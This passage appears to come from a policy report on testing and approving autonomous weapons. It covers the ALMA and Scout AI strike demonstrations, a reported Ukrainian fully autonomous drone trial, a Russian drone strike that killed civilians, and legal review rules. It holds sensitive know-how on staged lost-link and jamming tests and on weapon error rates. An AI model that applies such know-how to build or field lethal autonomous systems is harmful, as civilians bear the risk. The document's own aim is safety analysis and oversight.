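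That is a material change on any sensible reading, but ExecutiveGov's account does not define the term or identify who applies it. The wording is also somewhat circular, because reviewers can look again only if a change creates new risk, but they may need to look again to find out whether it does. If a service carries out an extra review out of caution, that review could also be recorded as a delay.

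The solution is to separate testing from review. The rule restricts repeated reviews but not tests, which Directive 3000.09 still requires after changes to an autonomous weapon. Any change to software that detects, classifies or selects targets could trigger an automatic comparison with the approved version, including on recordings of birds, airliners and friendly drones. If the new version made no new kind of dangerous mistake, a few unarmed flights might be enough. Otherwise, reviewers would re-examine target selection and anything that depends on it. For instance, they might have to redraw the danger zone if the interceptor now chased drones farther. The approved version could stay in service in the meantime.

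Nightly retraining would make the rule unworkable without an agreed trigger for a new review. Reviewers would face 30 reviews a month if every new model counted as a material change. If none did, an approval given in January could still cover software that behaves quite differently by June.

The Navy's accidents illustrate another weakness of reusing approvals for separate components. The boats and the autonomy software came from different companies, and part of the problem was how the boats and software communicated. Each could have passed its own tests. A safety file should therefore identify the exact combination of hardware and software tested, and where it was tested. An interceptor cleared for a desert range still needs separate clearance for a base beside an airport, even if every part is the same.

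### Testing under a new command

Hegseth launched Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West, the contact named in the July 2025 memorandum, runs the project. The reorganization would bring much drone testing closer to the people who want to field the drones. The National Law Review expects a small Pentagon office, the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, to lead technology development and developmental testing. A Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare would handle operational testing, training and deployment, while the armed services would still do most of the buying. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* also gives the portfolio manager oversight of JIATF-401, so the same office would influence the counter-drone safety reviews.

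The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a rival, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, in section 917 of its defence bill for 2027. It would have its own budget line and authority for operational testing, but less power over purchases than Hegseth wants. The House has no matching provision. According to the National Law Review, the president could create a command under existing law, although its special budgeting and buying powers may require legislation.

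Central testing could let one organisation keep a shared record of faults, so that an Army team would learn why the Navy's boats had stalled before it bought similar software. Crews who specialise in drones should also be better at testing them than a unit that sees a new model once a year. Testers with an interest in the result already exist, since the services run their own operational tests of weapons they hope to field.

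One command's view of acceptable risk could apply to nearly every drone. Many cheap drones will never reach the Pentagon's independent test office, which has lost about half its staff, so the command's own trial may be the last serious check before soldiers use them. The command's chief tester would need the right to refuse to pass a drone and to report failures outside the command, and should not be rated on how quickly drones are delivered.

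## AI-selected strikes on test ranges in Sweden and California

In the 2025 accidents, drones crashed, stalled or moved when they should have stayed still. In two demonstrations reported in early 2026, armed drones apparently hit their intended targets, but nobody approved the final attack. On a Swedish range, software ranked several objects and a drone attacked the top-ranked one. In California, language models related to those behind chatbots planned and ran a strike on a truck. Most of the public information about both tests comes from the companies that supplied the software.

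### The ALMA strike at Karlskoga

BAE Systems Bofors, a Swedish arms manufacturer, is developing a low-cost loitering munition called ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition). Its onboard AI comes from Scaleout Systems, a spin-off from Uppsala University that joined a NATO technology programme in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025).

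The strike took place in January 2026 during Winter Demo, a three-day event in Karlskoga, Sweden. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes how the drone found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's limits, and a person had pressed a button to start it. A pilot with a continuous connection to the drone stood by but did not take over.

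The drone searched for about 200 seconds and finished the mission in under 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. If it selected the vehicle at the end of its search, the pilot had at most about two minutes to notice a mistake. Taking control of the drone would not have helped once the explosive was falling.

Under the US definitions, this was an autonomous weapon because people had set the priorities but had not selected that vehicle. If the pilot could have stopped the attack in time, it was also operator-supervised. The mission, rather than the software, determined which kind of target came first, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Scaleout Systems*.

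Neither TechRadar nor Tom's Hardware identifies the other objects on the range. Picking out an armoured vehicle beside a shed and a car is much easier than picking one out among tractors and ambulances. Ranking also puts some object first even when none is a valid target. In that case the drone should attack nothing, and a test with only unsuitable objects would show whether it holds fire.

The number of strikes is also unclear. In February, Scaleout described an "arctic strike demonstration" at Karlskoga. Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate event, but it may have been the same flight, since it took place in the same town and also in snow. According to TechRadar, the release on Winter Demo from BAE, which leads the weapon's development, does not mention a strike.

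### The truck in California

In February, Scout AI (2026), an American company founded two years earlier, published a video of its Fury Orchestrator software directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. A commander stated an objective in ordinary language. Fury drew up a plan, which the commander had to approve before the mission began. The software then gave each vehicle its tasks and adjusted the plan as the situation changed.

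The announcement does not mention an explosive. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes what appears to be the same test in more detail. Without anyone intervening in real time, the ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released its drones, one of which hit an unarmed test truck and set off a charge on impact.

Scout AI says the operator was "in the loop for supervision", although an operator who only supervises is usually described as "on the loop". The commander approved the plan before a drone had found the truck, so that approval was not a check on whether the drone had found the right one.

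Neither Scout AI nor Jacobs quotes the commander's order, which determines whether this was an autonomous weapon. Under the US definitions, the weapon was semi-autonomous if the commander singled out that truck, however much the software did, and autonomous if the order covered any truck in the area.

### What the companies have disclosed

The table shows what people fixed in advance and how they could intervene. "Unpublished" means that Scout AI, Jacobs, TechRadar and Tom's Hardware do not report that detail.

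| | ALMA drone, Sweden | Scout AI drones, California |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Within limits set by people, apparently including a human-drawn map; size unpublished | A waypoint for the ground vehicle; the drones' search area is unpublished |
| Target types | Ranked by the mission's priorities | One test truck; other permitted targets unpublished |
| Start | Button press | Command phrase and approval of the plan |
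| Who could stop it | Standby pilot | A human supervisor, but any abort control is unpublished |
| Link | Continuous | Live video and data during the mission; response to a lost link unpublished |
| Standby pilot | Yes, unused | Unpublished |
| Munition | Dropped explosive, type unpublished | Charge that exploded on impact, type unpublished |
| Trials described | One, possibly two | One |
| Resting mainly on the company's word | That the drone did not need its link | That the commander approved the plan and a person supervised |

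Company marketing does not supply the missing information. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) applies the words "field validated" and "not a prototype" to the company's platform for training and distributing models, not to the ALMA drone. On its web page *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, Scaleout says its drones operated in "contested Arctic environments", but neither TechRadar nor Tom's Hardware reports any jamming during the strike.

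A single successful strike rules out only a failure rate above 95%, by the calculation used earlier for the missile shots, and even that assumes the team reported every attempt. A company could film five attempts and publish only the best one, and the video would look the same. Auterion (2026), a drone software company, disclosed a little more about its own test that January. It named the range, Camp Blanding in Florida, and reported that one operator commanded three armed drones against three targets while members of four US armed services watched. But this is also a company's account, and it includes no record of earlier attempts.

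*Tested new defense technology during Arctic Strike 2024*, an article from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), describes a 2024 trial of uncrewed systems. Lars Lervik, the head of the Norwegian army, told visitors there that they would see an experiment, not a demonstration, and that it was "okay if everything doesn't work today". Testers who expect to be judged on one flight have good reason to choose an easy scene.

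### What a standby pilot leaves unmeasured

Flying an untried armed drone without a standby pilot or a working link is a needless risk. The pilot can use the link to break off an attack on the wrong vehicle, and the range safety officer can use it to see which object the software has chosen. Janes, the defence publisher, photographed standby pilots at a British test of an eight-drone swarm in April 2026, although in operations AI would control such a swarm and people would decide on lethal force.

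It is difficult to infer from such a flight how the weapon would behave alone. TechRadar concludes that Scaleout has shown detection, ranking and targeting can run without a data link. There is a reasonable argument for this, because the drone's onboard computer did all the processing and the pilot did nothing. The drone would probably have chosen the same vehicle in the same scene with its radio unplugged.

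But losing a link in combat also triggers the drone's lost-link behaviour, which a connected flight never uses. A jammer may disrupt satellite navigation as well as the radio, and the drone could then misjudge whether a vehicle is inside its permitted area. An operator's order to cancel may also never reach the drone.

The pilot can also hide the software's mistakes. Suppose the software chooses the wrong object on 5% of flights and the pilot stops nine out of ten of those attacks. Testers who count only completed attacks will record a wrong one on 0.5% of flights. If jamming cuts off the pilot, the rate rises to 5%, although the software is no worse. Testers therefore need to count every intervention as a software failure. In the ALMA test the pilot reportedly had nothing to correct, which is encouraging, but it also means the flight gave no evidence that the pilot would have caught an error.

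Scaleout has tested a lost link on other equipment. In a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, which the company described in June 2026, it degraded and then cut the connection to a computer in an Uppsala laboratory. Tom's Hardware reported that the computer kept analysing images at full speed, stored its detections and sent the most urgent data first when the connection returned. This is the right kind of test, but it used surveillance equipment in a laboratory, so it could not show whether an armed drone that lost its link would stray off course or release a weapon.

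Other drones have done badly under jamming. In an Alaska trial summarised by C4ISRNET, a defence news site, one American drone repeatedly failed to find its target while jammed and eventually crashed into a hill. Fortune (2025) reported that the V-BAT, a surveillance drone made by Shield AI, passed demanding Ukrainian jamming tests in 2024 only after eight months of changes.

### A staged test with the link cut

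To test a weapon without its operator, a team has to cut the operator's link while keeping the ability to end the flight. It can do this with two separate radio links. One carries video and commands between the operator and the drone, and the team cuts this link for the test. The other, which the team protects, carries only the range safety officer's order to the flight termination system. The targeting software receives nothing from either link.

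The test could then proceed in five stages:

1. The team freezes the software version and writes down the permitted area, targets and time. It also decides what the drone should do when the link breaks: abandon the mission, finish an attack on a target it has already selected, or go on searching. Each choice needs its own pass mark.
2. The drone flies unarmed with the link working. The pilot intervenes only if someone is in danger, but notes every selection that he or she would have stopped. Some scenes contain civilian vehicles and some contain no valid target.
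3. The team repeats the same scenes, still unarmed, and cuts the operator's link at different moments: before the search, after the software has selected a target, during the final approach, and just before the operator sends an order to cancel. Any difference from the second stage shows what the link or the pilot was contributing.
4. The team replaces the clean cut with a weak, delayed or intermittent signal and with false position data. This work should start in a shielded chamber, because jamming outdoors could affect passing aircraft or the range's own safety link.
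5. The drone carries an inert munition with the link cut, and finally, on a few flights, a live one. Nobody is inside the area it could reach, and the range still has its geofence and termination system.

A wrong selection at any stage sends the team back to find the cause, and new targeting software starts again at the second stage.

Most of this testing is affordable because the drone comes back. The team would need 299 unarmed flights without an error to claim with 95% confidence that the software chooses wrongly on fewer than 1% of flights without a link. At 320 seconds each, the length of the ALMA mission, those flights would take about 27 hours in the air, spread over 15 days at 20 flights a day. The scenes would have to vary enough to make the flights fairly independent, and preparing them might take longer than flying.

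Such a test would partly close the gap by showing a buyer whether the drone obeys its limits when nobody can correct it. In combat, however, an enemy may use an unfamiliar jammer, and there will be no range safety officer on a protected frequency. The live flights will also be too few to show how often the complete weapon fails.

### The case for holding such tests

Armed forces want these weapons because jamming makes remotely controlled drones unreliable. *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (Defense News, 2025) cites a CSIS analysis that found some drones in Ukraine's June 2025 attack deep inside Russia probably used AI to reach their targets if they lost contact with their operators. The title of TechRadar's interview with Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, summarizes the engineering argument: *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection,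 not assuming more connectivity*.

Sweden is also buying drones, including strike systems. On 12 January 2026 its defence ministry announced 4 billion kronor (about $423 million) for them, with deliveries between 2026 and 2028, Army Technology reported. Another Swedish company has since shown an interceptor whose data link is optional, according to Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor*. If armed forces are going to buy such weapons anyway, it is better for them to see the early failures on a closed range. ALMA had no procurement order when Tom's Hardware wrote about it, so poor results could still influence the decision.

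Pål Jonson, the Swedish defence minister, said of an earlier drone-swarm project that the country would "need to take some risks" to build its defences faster (Brussels Signal, *Sweden to test drone swarm as country bolsters NATO defence*, 2025). Such risks are easier to accept when the danger is that a drone misses its target. But an operator may be unable to recall a drone that keeps attacking through jamming, which endangers the people inside a vehicle if the drone has chosen it by mistake.

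Frequent updates would make even a good test go out of date. TecnoAndroid quotes Hellander as saying that a model trained in a desert works poorly in a city, and that the lasting advantage comes from releasing several new versions during a single day or operation. A 15-day test is too slow to check each of those versions. Scaleout says its platform records every version of a model, which would help investigators identify which one made a mistake but would not show that the next one was safe. One compromise would be to allow quick updates to the software that only suggests targets to people, and to freeze the version that may attack without approval until testers have checked its replacement.

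### Language models directing weapons

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose experiments on automation bias were described earlier, supports work like Scout AI's, with reservations. According to Jacobs, he thinks the United States needs AI in defence to stay competitive, but says it is hard to verify that large models behave reliably and securely. Civilian versions sometimes fail at much simpler tasks, such as online shopping.

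These two views are compatible, because a demonstration can show that a language model can coordinate a strike without showing how often it would coordinate the wrong one. Verification has to establish that error rate, and the Pentagon's test manual gives testers little help with this because it leaves out generative AI.

ALMA's software is easier to check than a language model in one respect, because testers can show it labelled pictures and count the mistakes. A language model produces a plan, and the same order can be worded in many ways and may have several good plans. Even the "simple verbal orders" described in New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* can be ambiguous. For example, "Destroy the truck by the hangar" is unclear if two trucks are parked there. Testers could give the software the same order in 50 different wordings and check whether the plans differ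 in target or area. They could also give it ambiguous orders and check that it asks for clarification.

Errors can also build up across models. In Scout AI's system, a large model plans the mission and smaller ones carry out parts of it on the vehicles. If a mission needed four steps, each correct 99% of the time, and no later step caught an earlier mistake, about 4% of missions would go wrong. Testers would miss this if they only tested each model separately, so they have to run the whole system together.

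Fury can change the plan after the commander approves it. A new route around a fallen tree hardly needs another approval, but a different target, a larger area or a later attack should require one. Scout AI says that Fury itself enforces limits on timing and on what the vehicles are authorized to do. The same program therefore makes the plan and enforces its limits, a weakness similar to running a geofence on the same computer as the AI. A separate arming control with fixed limits that the language models could not alter would be a stronger safeguard, but the announcement does not mention one.

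Scout AI's leaders told reporters that its safeguards follow US defence rules and the Geneva Conventions, and that the software operates under defined rules of engagement. These claims describe the system's design, and the company has not published error rates to support them. It estimated in early 2026 that the system needed at least another year of development. It has since raised $100 million, and it trains its models on vehicles at a US military base in central California, according to OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock's Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war*. It therefore appears to have the money and space for a long series of unarmed trials.

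## Ukraine and the testing of autonomous drones in combat

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker described a battlefield trial in which nobody could take over the drones, unlike the ALMA drone's flight over a Swedish range, where a pilot stood by. He said ten drones had searched part of the front line near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed Russian soldiers whom no operator had selected.

### The trial near Bakhmut

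Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of Aero Center, told journalists about the trial at an event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. New Scientist published the story on 10 June, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The Ukrainian news site Glavcom reports that the operators set ten quadcopters to search a defined stretch of the front in a mode called "Terminator", which attacked anything the recognition software detected. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy, after which the operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and Kokhanovskyy summed up the findings as a couple of soldiers and one truck.

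The year of the trial is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* dates it to 2024, which fits Kokhanovskyy's "two years ago". But he also said it happened during a counter-offensive, and Ukraine's main counter-offensive around Bakhmut began in June 2023.

It is also unclear who authorised the trial. *Ukraine*, Toggweiler's report for the Swiss news site Watson, attributes it to a Ukrainian unit, but neither Glavcom nor the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal names the unit or the person who gave permission. Neither explains how the area was chosen or whether anyone checked it for civilians. Such a check would have gone out of date quickly, because in the ten minutes before the drones began to search, a person on foot could have walked about 800 metres into the area, and a car at 30 kilometres an hour could have driven five kilometres.

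Many news outlets have repeated the story, but they all rely on what one man told reporters. According to 24 Kanal, nobody has published a video of the attack or any other proof. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) begins its assessment with "If true". Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he benefits from a reputation for advanced technology. But he was describing a trial that Ukrainian rules appear to forbid, so he also risked harming his relationship with the government that buys his products.

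The inspection afterwards was also weak evidence, because ordinary drones or artillery at the front could have destroyed any burnt-out truck that a piloted drone filmed. To show that the autonomous drones were responsible, the unit would have needed pictures of the same ground from just before the attack.

Even if a different drone hit each of the two soldiers and the truck, seven other drones are unaccounted for. That is hard to square with Kokhanovskyy's description of the mode, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The seven may have found nothing, crashed, struck the same targets again or attacked something that the inspection missed. Their flights matter to a tester at least as much as the three that apparently worked.

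If the account is accurate, it is the first public acknowledgement that such a weapon has killed people. Glavcom notes that a 2021 UN report suggested a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed any deaths.

### What Ukraine permits

Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine had not used the technology widely because the defence ministry bars full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Others at the same event told reporters that a person must identify and confirm the target, although AI may help with every earlier step. Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose drone regiment took no part in the trial, said that his unit's drones can lock on to a target, follow it and steer themselves over the last few metres, but that an operator is always involved. Under the US definitions, drones used this way are semi-autonomous. In October 2026 Ukrainian soldiers also told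 Radio Europa Liberă, for *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) ("Ukraine tests AI-based drones"), that people still decide whether to attack.

Neither Glavcom nor 24 Kanal quotes the ministry's rule or gives its date. If the rule was in force during the trial near Bakhmut, the unit either broke it or had an exemption, and the official who granted the exemption should have a record of it. If the ministry adopted the rule later, the trial may have been one of the reasons.

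Kokhanovskyy said that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rule. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, and a person still has to confirm each attack. Interceptors are probably the best case for an exception, because the Russian Shahed drones they target have nobody aboard and arrive in large numbers. US policy already exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review for similar reasons. But an interceptor still needs to recognise friendly aircraft, which the Patriot missile system failed to do in 2003.

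Ukraine has tested drones that choose their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The New York Times about the tests. An article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia is testing a new AI weapon. There are first victims"), reports that the targets were fuel depots and military equipment. Fedorov said that no civilians had died.

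The tests are hard to reconcile with a strict ban on autonomy in the final stage. The ministry may have made an exception for tests, relaxed the rule, or interpreted it as covering only attacks on people. That interpretation would be difficult to apply, because fuel depots have staff and military vehicles have crews. Still, a fixed depot is a much safer place to test than a stretch of front line, because planners can study it for days and it will not move before the drone arrives.

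Foreign companies also want to test their products in Ukraine, which Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) calls a "live-fire lab". Reuters reported in July 2025 that Brave1, a state-backed defence technology group, was letting them do so at the front under a scheme called Test in Ukraine. A company sends its weapon and trains Ukrainian troops online, then the troops try the weapon and report back. Reuters mentioned no safety conditions, such as a range trial beforehand or a rule on who can stop a test. Ukraine may have set some privately, and its ban on final-stage autonomy should also apply to foreign weapons. But the engineers who know the software's weaknesses may be abroad when something goes wrong, so the soldiers would need the authority to stop a trial without asking the company.

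Ukraine also shares its data. On 12 March 2026 Fedorov announced that partners could train AI on millions of labelled images from thousands of combat missions, according to the Romanian news report *Războiul viitorului* ("The war of the future", Antena 3, 2026). The images should make the software better at recognising real camouflaged vehicles. Ukraine would be wise to hold some of them back as an independent test set.

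### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. It hit the wall of a building next to the station and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Bubynets had tried to run as the drone came towards her, and she died after reaching hospital.

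The strike was an attack on a city rather than a test, because the people who launched the drone meant it to hit a petrol station where civilians were likely to be. However, Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Russian developers may have learned something from the strike.

Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators concluded that the drone had chosen its exact target without an operator. They told The New York Times that people had programmed it to fly to that petrol station, and that its software then looked for an object it had been trained to recognise, probably a propane tank. The table separates their findings from their inferences. It draws on summaries of the investigation by Rzeczpospolita, Meduza (*NYT*, 2026) and The Insider (*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled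 drone*, 2026).

| What investigators found | What they inferred | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, but no antennas for contact with an operator | Nobody was steering | A drone can also follow a stored route without choosing a target |
| No radio signals from the group of about six drones | The whole group flew without operators | The same |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer | The drone could analyse its own video | The computer has many uses, including navigation |
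| Unencrypted pictures of the terrain | The drone could find its way by comparing them with what its camera saw | This shows how it navigated, not how it chose a target |
| Code that listed types of object | The software could recognise and attack them, including propane tanks | What it selected in its last seconds |

The code is the most important evidence. Navigation from stored pictures is weaker evidence because the technique is old. Tomahawk cruise missiles have used it since the 1980s, according to a study by the Ukrainian technology site AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute. The computer alone is even weaker evidence, since the Swedish ALMA drone carries one from the same family.

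The evidence that Russia has such drones is stronger than the evidence that this drone was one of them. The reporters photographed computers inside two drones that had failed to explode in other attacks, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukrainian officials say they examined that drone's computer too. Digital Trends repeats this as a finding, whereas The Insider says the computers came from other drones. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings hold up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting.

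Russia had probably used such drones before. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of another model, the V2U, which also had no equipment for contact with an operator. It selected targets by itself and flew in groups that coordinated through visual markings. On 3 July, three days before the strike, Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov warned that Russia was now using an autonomous version of its Molniya drone in large numbers against Zaporizhzhia. According to the Ukrainian news site DS News, he added that a drone detector would no longer save people. Many portable detectors pick up the radio signals between a drone and its operator, so they cannot warn people on the ground about a drone that has no radio link.

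The reports suggest that the deaths resulted from a fault in obstacle avoidance rather than target selection. If the software was aiming for a propane tank, it may have recognised the tank correctly and then failed to steer around a building. The flight would then have passed a test that scored only target selection. A pilot might have avoided the building or broken off the attack. But a piloted drone would also have endangered the people at the petrol station, because its operators had chosen to attack a place that civilians used.

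### What only combat can provide

Battlefield evidence is hard to replace because a test range can produce only the jamming its engineers know about, and an enemy changes its methods as soon as they stop working. In Zaporizhzhia, residents have hung plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks so that drone software will not recognise the tanks. Few test teams would have thought to include such a disguise.

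Russia already relies on such evidence. According to CSIS, it expands production of new drone designs only after they have proved effective in battle, and civilian engineers often develop them outside the established arms industry. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, thinks Russian developers are using the attacks there as training for the technology and looking for errors to correct. A country that refused to learn from combat could fall behind an enemy that was learning from it.

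Soldiers also need drones that work when the link fails. According to AIN's study, a drone that navigates by camera does not depend on satellite signals. The equipment is cheap and light, and engineers can move it from one aircraft to another. Supporters of military AI add that a drone can reassess the scene just before impact, while nobody can call back an artillery shell. If the alternative is to shell the whole area, a drone that recognises military vehicles might kill fewer civilians.

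That comparison depends on the drone being selective. A drone that attacks everything its software detects loses much of its advantage over a shell. Both armies also avoid radio jamming without autonomy, by flying drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them, although the cable can snag and limits their range. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, argues that human control is still more effective at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical.

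The Bakhmut trial also made poor use of the realistic conditions that combat offers. If the drones encountered jamming or decoys, the operators could not see how the software responded. They saw only what was left on the ground, from which they could tell that the drones had killed someone, but not whether the drones had recognised a soldier, attacked anything warm or crashed near a truck.

Armed forces can collect better evidence from the front without letting software decide whom to kill. They could put the targeting software on unarmed reconnaissance drones, let it record which objects it would have attacked, and have people check its choices when the drones return. The software would face real enemy jamming and camouflage. Some drones would be lost, probably those that met the worst conditions, so the results would look somewhat too good. Any archive of combat video has the same problem,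 because missions that lose their video early leave few images. Testers could partly correct for this by counting every lost drone as a failure unless evidence shows otherwise.

### Who bears the risk

A safety officer can clear a test range of everyone the weapon might hit, but nobody can do this on a battlefield. Some residents stayed in towns such as Chasiv Yar while the fighting was close by. During a counter-offensive, the attacking army's own troops may also move into an area that was empty when the operators marked it on the map. The law of war also protects medics and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The published accounts of "Terminator" mode do not explain how it would have recognised any of these people.

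The lack of consent is a less straightforward objection. Enemy soldiers do not consent to any weapon, and an army may lawfully attack them with one it has never used before. They have no special claim to face only well-tested weapons, provided that the weapon can distinguish them from people whom the law protects. The objection is much stronger for civilians. The people of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar could not weigh the risks and refuse, as volunteers in a medical trial can, or even know that a test was under way, as workers on a test range do.

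Combat tests also tend to leave poor records. The opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that when a drone flies without a link behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. This is true of the Bakhmut trial as Kokhanovskyy described it, but not of every such weapon, since investigators in Ukraine have read the computers of Russian drones that failed to explode. Developers could keep a record of the strike by fitting a recorder that survives the blast or by sending a second drone to film the attack. Either measure would add cost, and an enemy that recovered the recorder might learn how the software works.

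No outsider observed the trial, so only the people who had launched the drones or had an interest in selling them could report a mistake. Even if all ten drones had attacked lawful targets, the true rate of wrong attacks could have been as high as 26%, by the calculation used earlier for test firings.

If something had gone wrong, it would also have been hard to say whether the programmer, the commander who launched the drones or the government that permitted the test was responsible, a question raised in Small Wars Journal. Some lawyers argue that existing law already covers this, because whoever deploys a weapon is responsible for taking precautions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that international criminal law requires intent connected to a particular attack, and that prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone killed someone unforeseeably while nobody was watching. He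 wants a binding treaty that would also make the companies liable.

The two views conflict less over the Bakhmut trial than over the strike in Zaporizhzhia. A commander who sends drones to destroy everything in an area can foresee that they will attack whoever is there, so the main issue is whether he had good grounds to believe that only enemy soldiers were there. An army can settle this question of evidence in advance by requiring a signed order that records the area, the time limit, the latest check for civilians and the officer who approved the attack. In Zaporizhzhia the operators picked a petrol station in an inhabited city, and a more reliable drone would only have been more likely to hit it.

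## Approval systems in Britain and Japan

Ukraine may have carried out a legal review of the "Terminator" drones before the trial near Bakhmut, but nobody has published one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Ukraine, Britain and Japan have all joined, requires states to review every new weapon. Britain and Japan have since added their own approval rules for military AI.

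### The legal review under Article 36

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Government lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also consider whether the weapon would cause needless suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody could direct it at a military target or limit its effects. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires similar legal reviews.

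The lawyers can approve a weapon with conditions, such as limiting it to open desert if its use in a town would be unlawful. They judge the weapon's normal, expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it.

The duty under Article 36 begins with the study of a weapon, so a government should start the review at the concept stage and return to it before buying the weapon and before fielding it. At the concept stage, the lawyers can stop a bad idea before much money is spent on it, but they can judge only what the designers intend. Later they can use test results. Article 36 does not forbid firing a prototype on a range before the review is complete, and for an autonomous weapon the lawyers could hardly finish the review without such tests.

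For an ordinary guided bomb, the lawyers need figures on accuracy, fragments and duds, and can leave the choice of target to the pilot. When software chooses the target, they also need to know how often it mistakes protected people and objects for targets in different surroundings. For example, a drone might wrongly select 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles in open desert and 1 in 50 among farm traffic. If it passes two civilian vehicles on a desert flight, the chance of a wrong attack is about 0.2%. If it passes 40 on a rural road, and the errors are independent, the chance is 55%. Averaging the two error rates would hide this difference, which could determine where the weapon is lawful. The lawyers also need results on jamming, lost links and whether the drone keeps to its area and time limit, because a commander who can't predict these things can't take the precautions that the law requires.

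Article 36 sets no acceptable error rate. It does not oblige a state to publish its reviews either, and no outside body inspects them.

If the software changes after the legal review, the weapon may no longer behave as it did when the lawyers approved it. Repeating the review after every monthly update would be impractical. The lawyers could instead list the facts their approval depends on, such as the error rate in each kind of terrain, and reopen the review if tests of a new version contradict any of them. The list must include a separate rate for each kind of error, because the law gives special protection to some objects, such as ambulances. This method can't work for a drone that keeps learning during missions, because nobody would have tested the version that makes the attack.

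### Who owns the risk in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), covers military AI from weapons to personnel software. It requires projects to take legal advice at the start and at relevant later stages, but it does not mention Article 36 or replace the Article 36 review. The ministry describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools for complying with it were still in development.

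Each main branch of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all had done so by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal. This officer checks that projects have proper assurance and that someone manages the risk when a team trades off an ethical principle against military effectiveness. The risk owner, the person who accepts the danger a system poses, judges whether the evidence is good enough. When a system moves from its developers to the troops, the receiving branch's senior officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Someone should therefore always be responsible for a fault, whereas responsibility was much less clear in the Bakhmut trial.

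Officials combine the likelihood and impact of ethical harm into one of five ratings. The branch running the project handles minor and moderate risks, and a department-wide body such as the Investments Approvals Committee handles major ones. The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, decides on severe and critical risks, though ministers decide in exceptional cases. AI in weapons merits "special attention", but a weapon apparently goes to the under-secretary or ministers only if its risk is rated severe or critical.

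The rating depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. This is a weakness for autonomous weapons. In the earlier example of a drone with a standby pilot, officials would base the rating on the 0.5% of flights that ended in a wrong attack, even though jamming the pilot's link could raise that to 5%. A cautious assessor would also rate the risk with the link cut. The detailed framework for assessing risk is in Part 2 of JSP 936, which is not public.

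### The evidence a British project needs

A weapon's safety case must include the hazards that AI adds, such as bad training data. JSP 936 requires a team to have more confidence in the weapon's performance figures when a failure could do more harm, but it doesn't set a number of trials.

The team must define the conditions the AI is designed for, called its operational design domain, then test it throughout that domain, including at the edges. It must also show that the AI behaves safely outside it. For a drone trained on desert scenes, this would mean flying it over a forest and checking that it holds fire. Independent checkers need data separate from the developers'. After an update, the team has to test old behaviour as well as new, because retraining can break behaviour that was previously correct.

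If a system has several levels of autonomy, the team must assess the effects on people at every level. This is stricter than the US directive, under which a company might argue that an autonomous mode does not count because nobody intends to use it. The ministry also requires teams to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, and bars them from adopting AI where gaps in the evidence leave too much risk.

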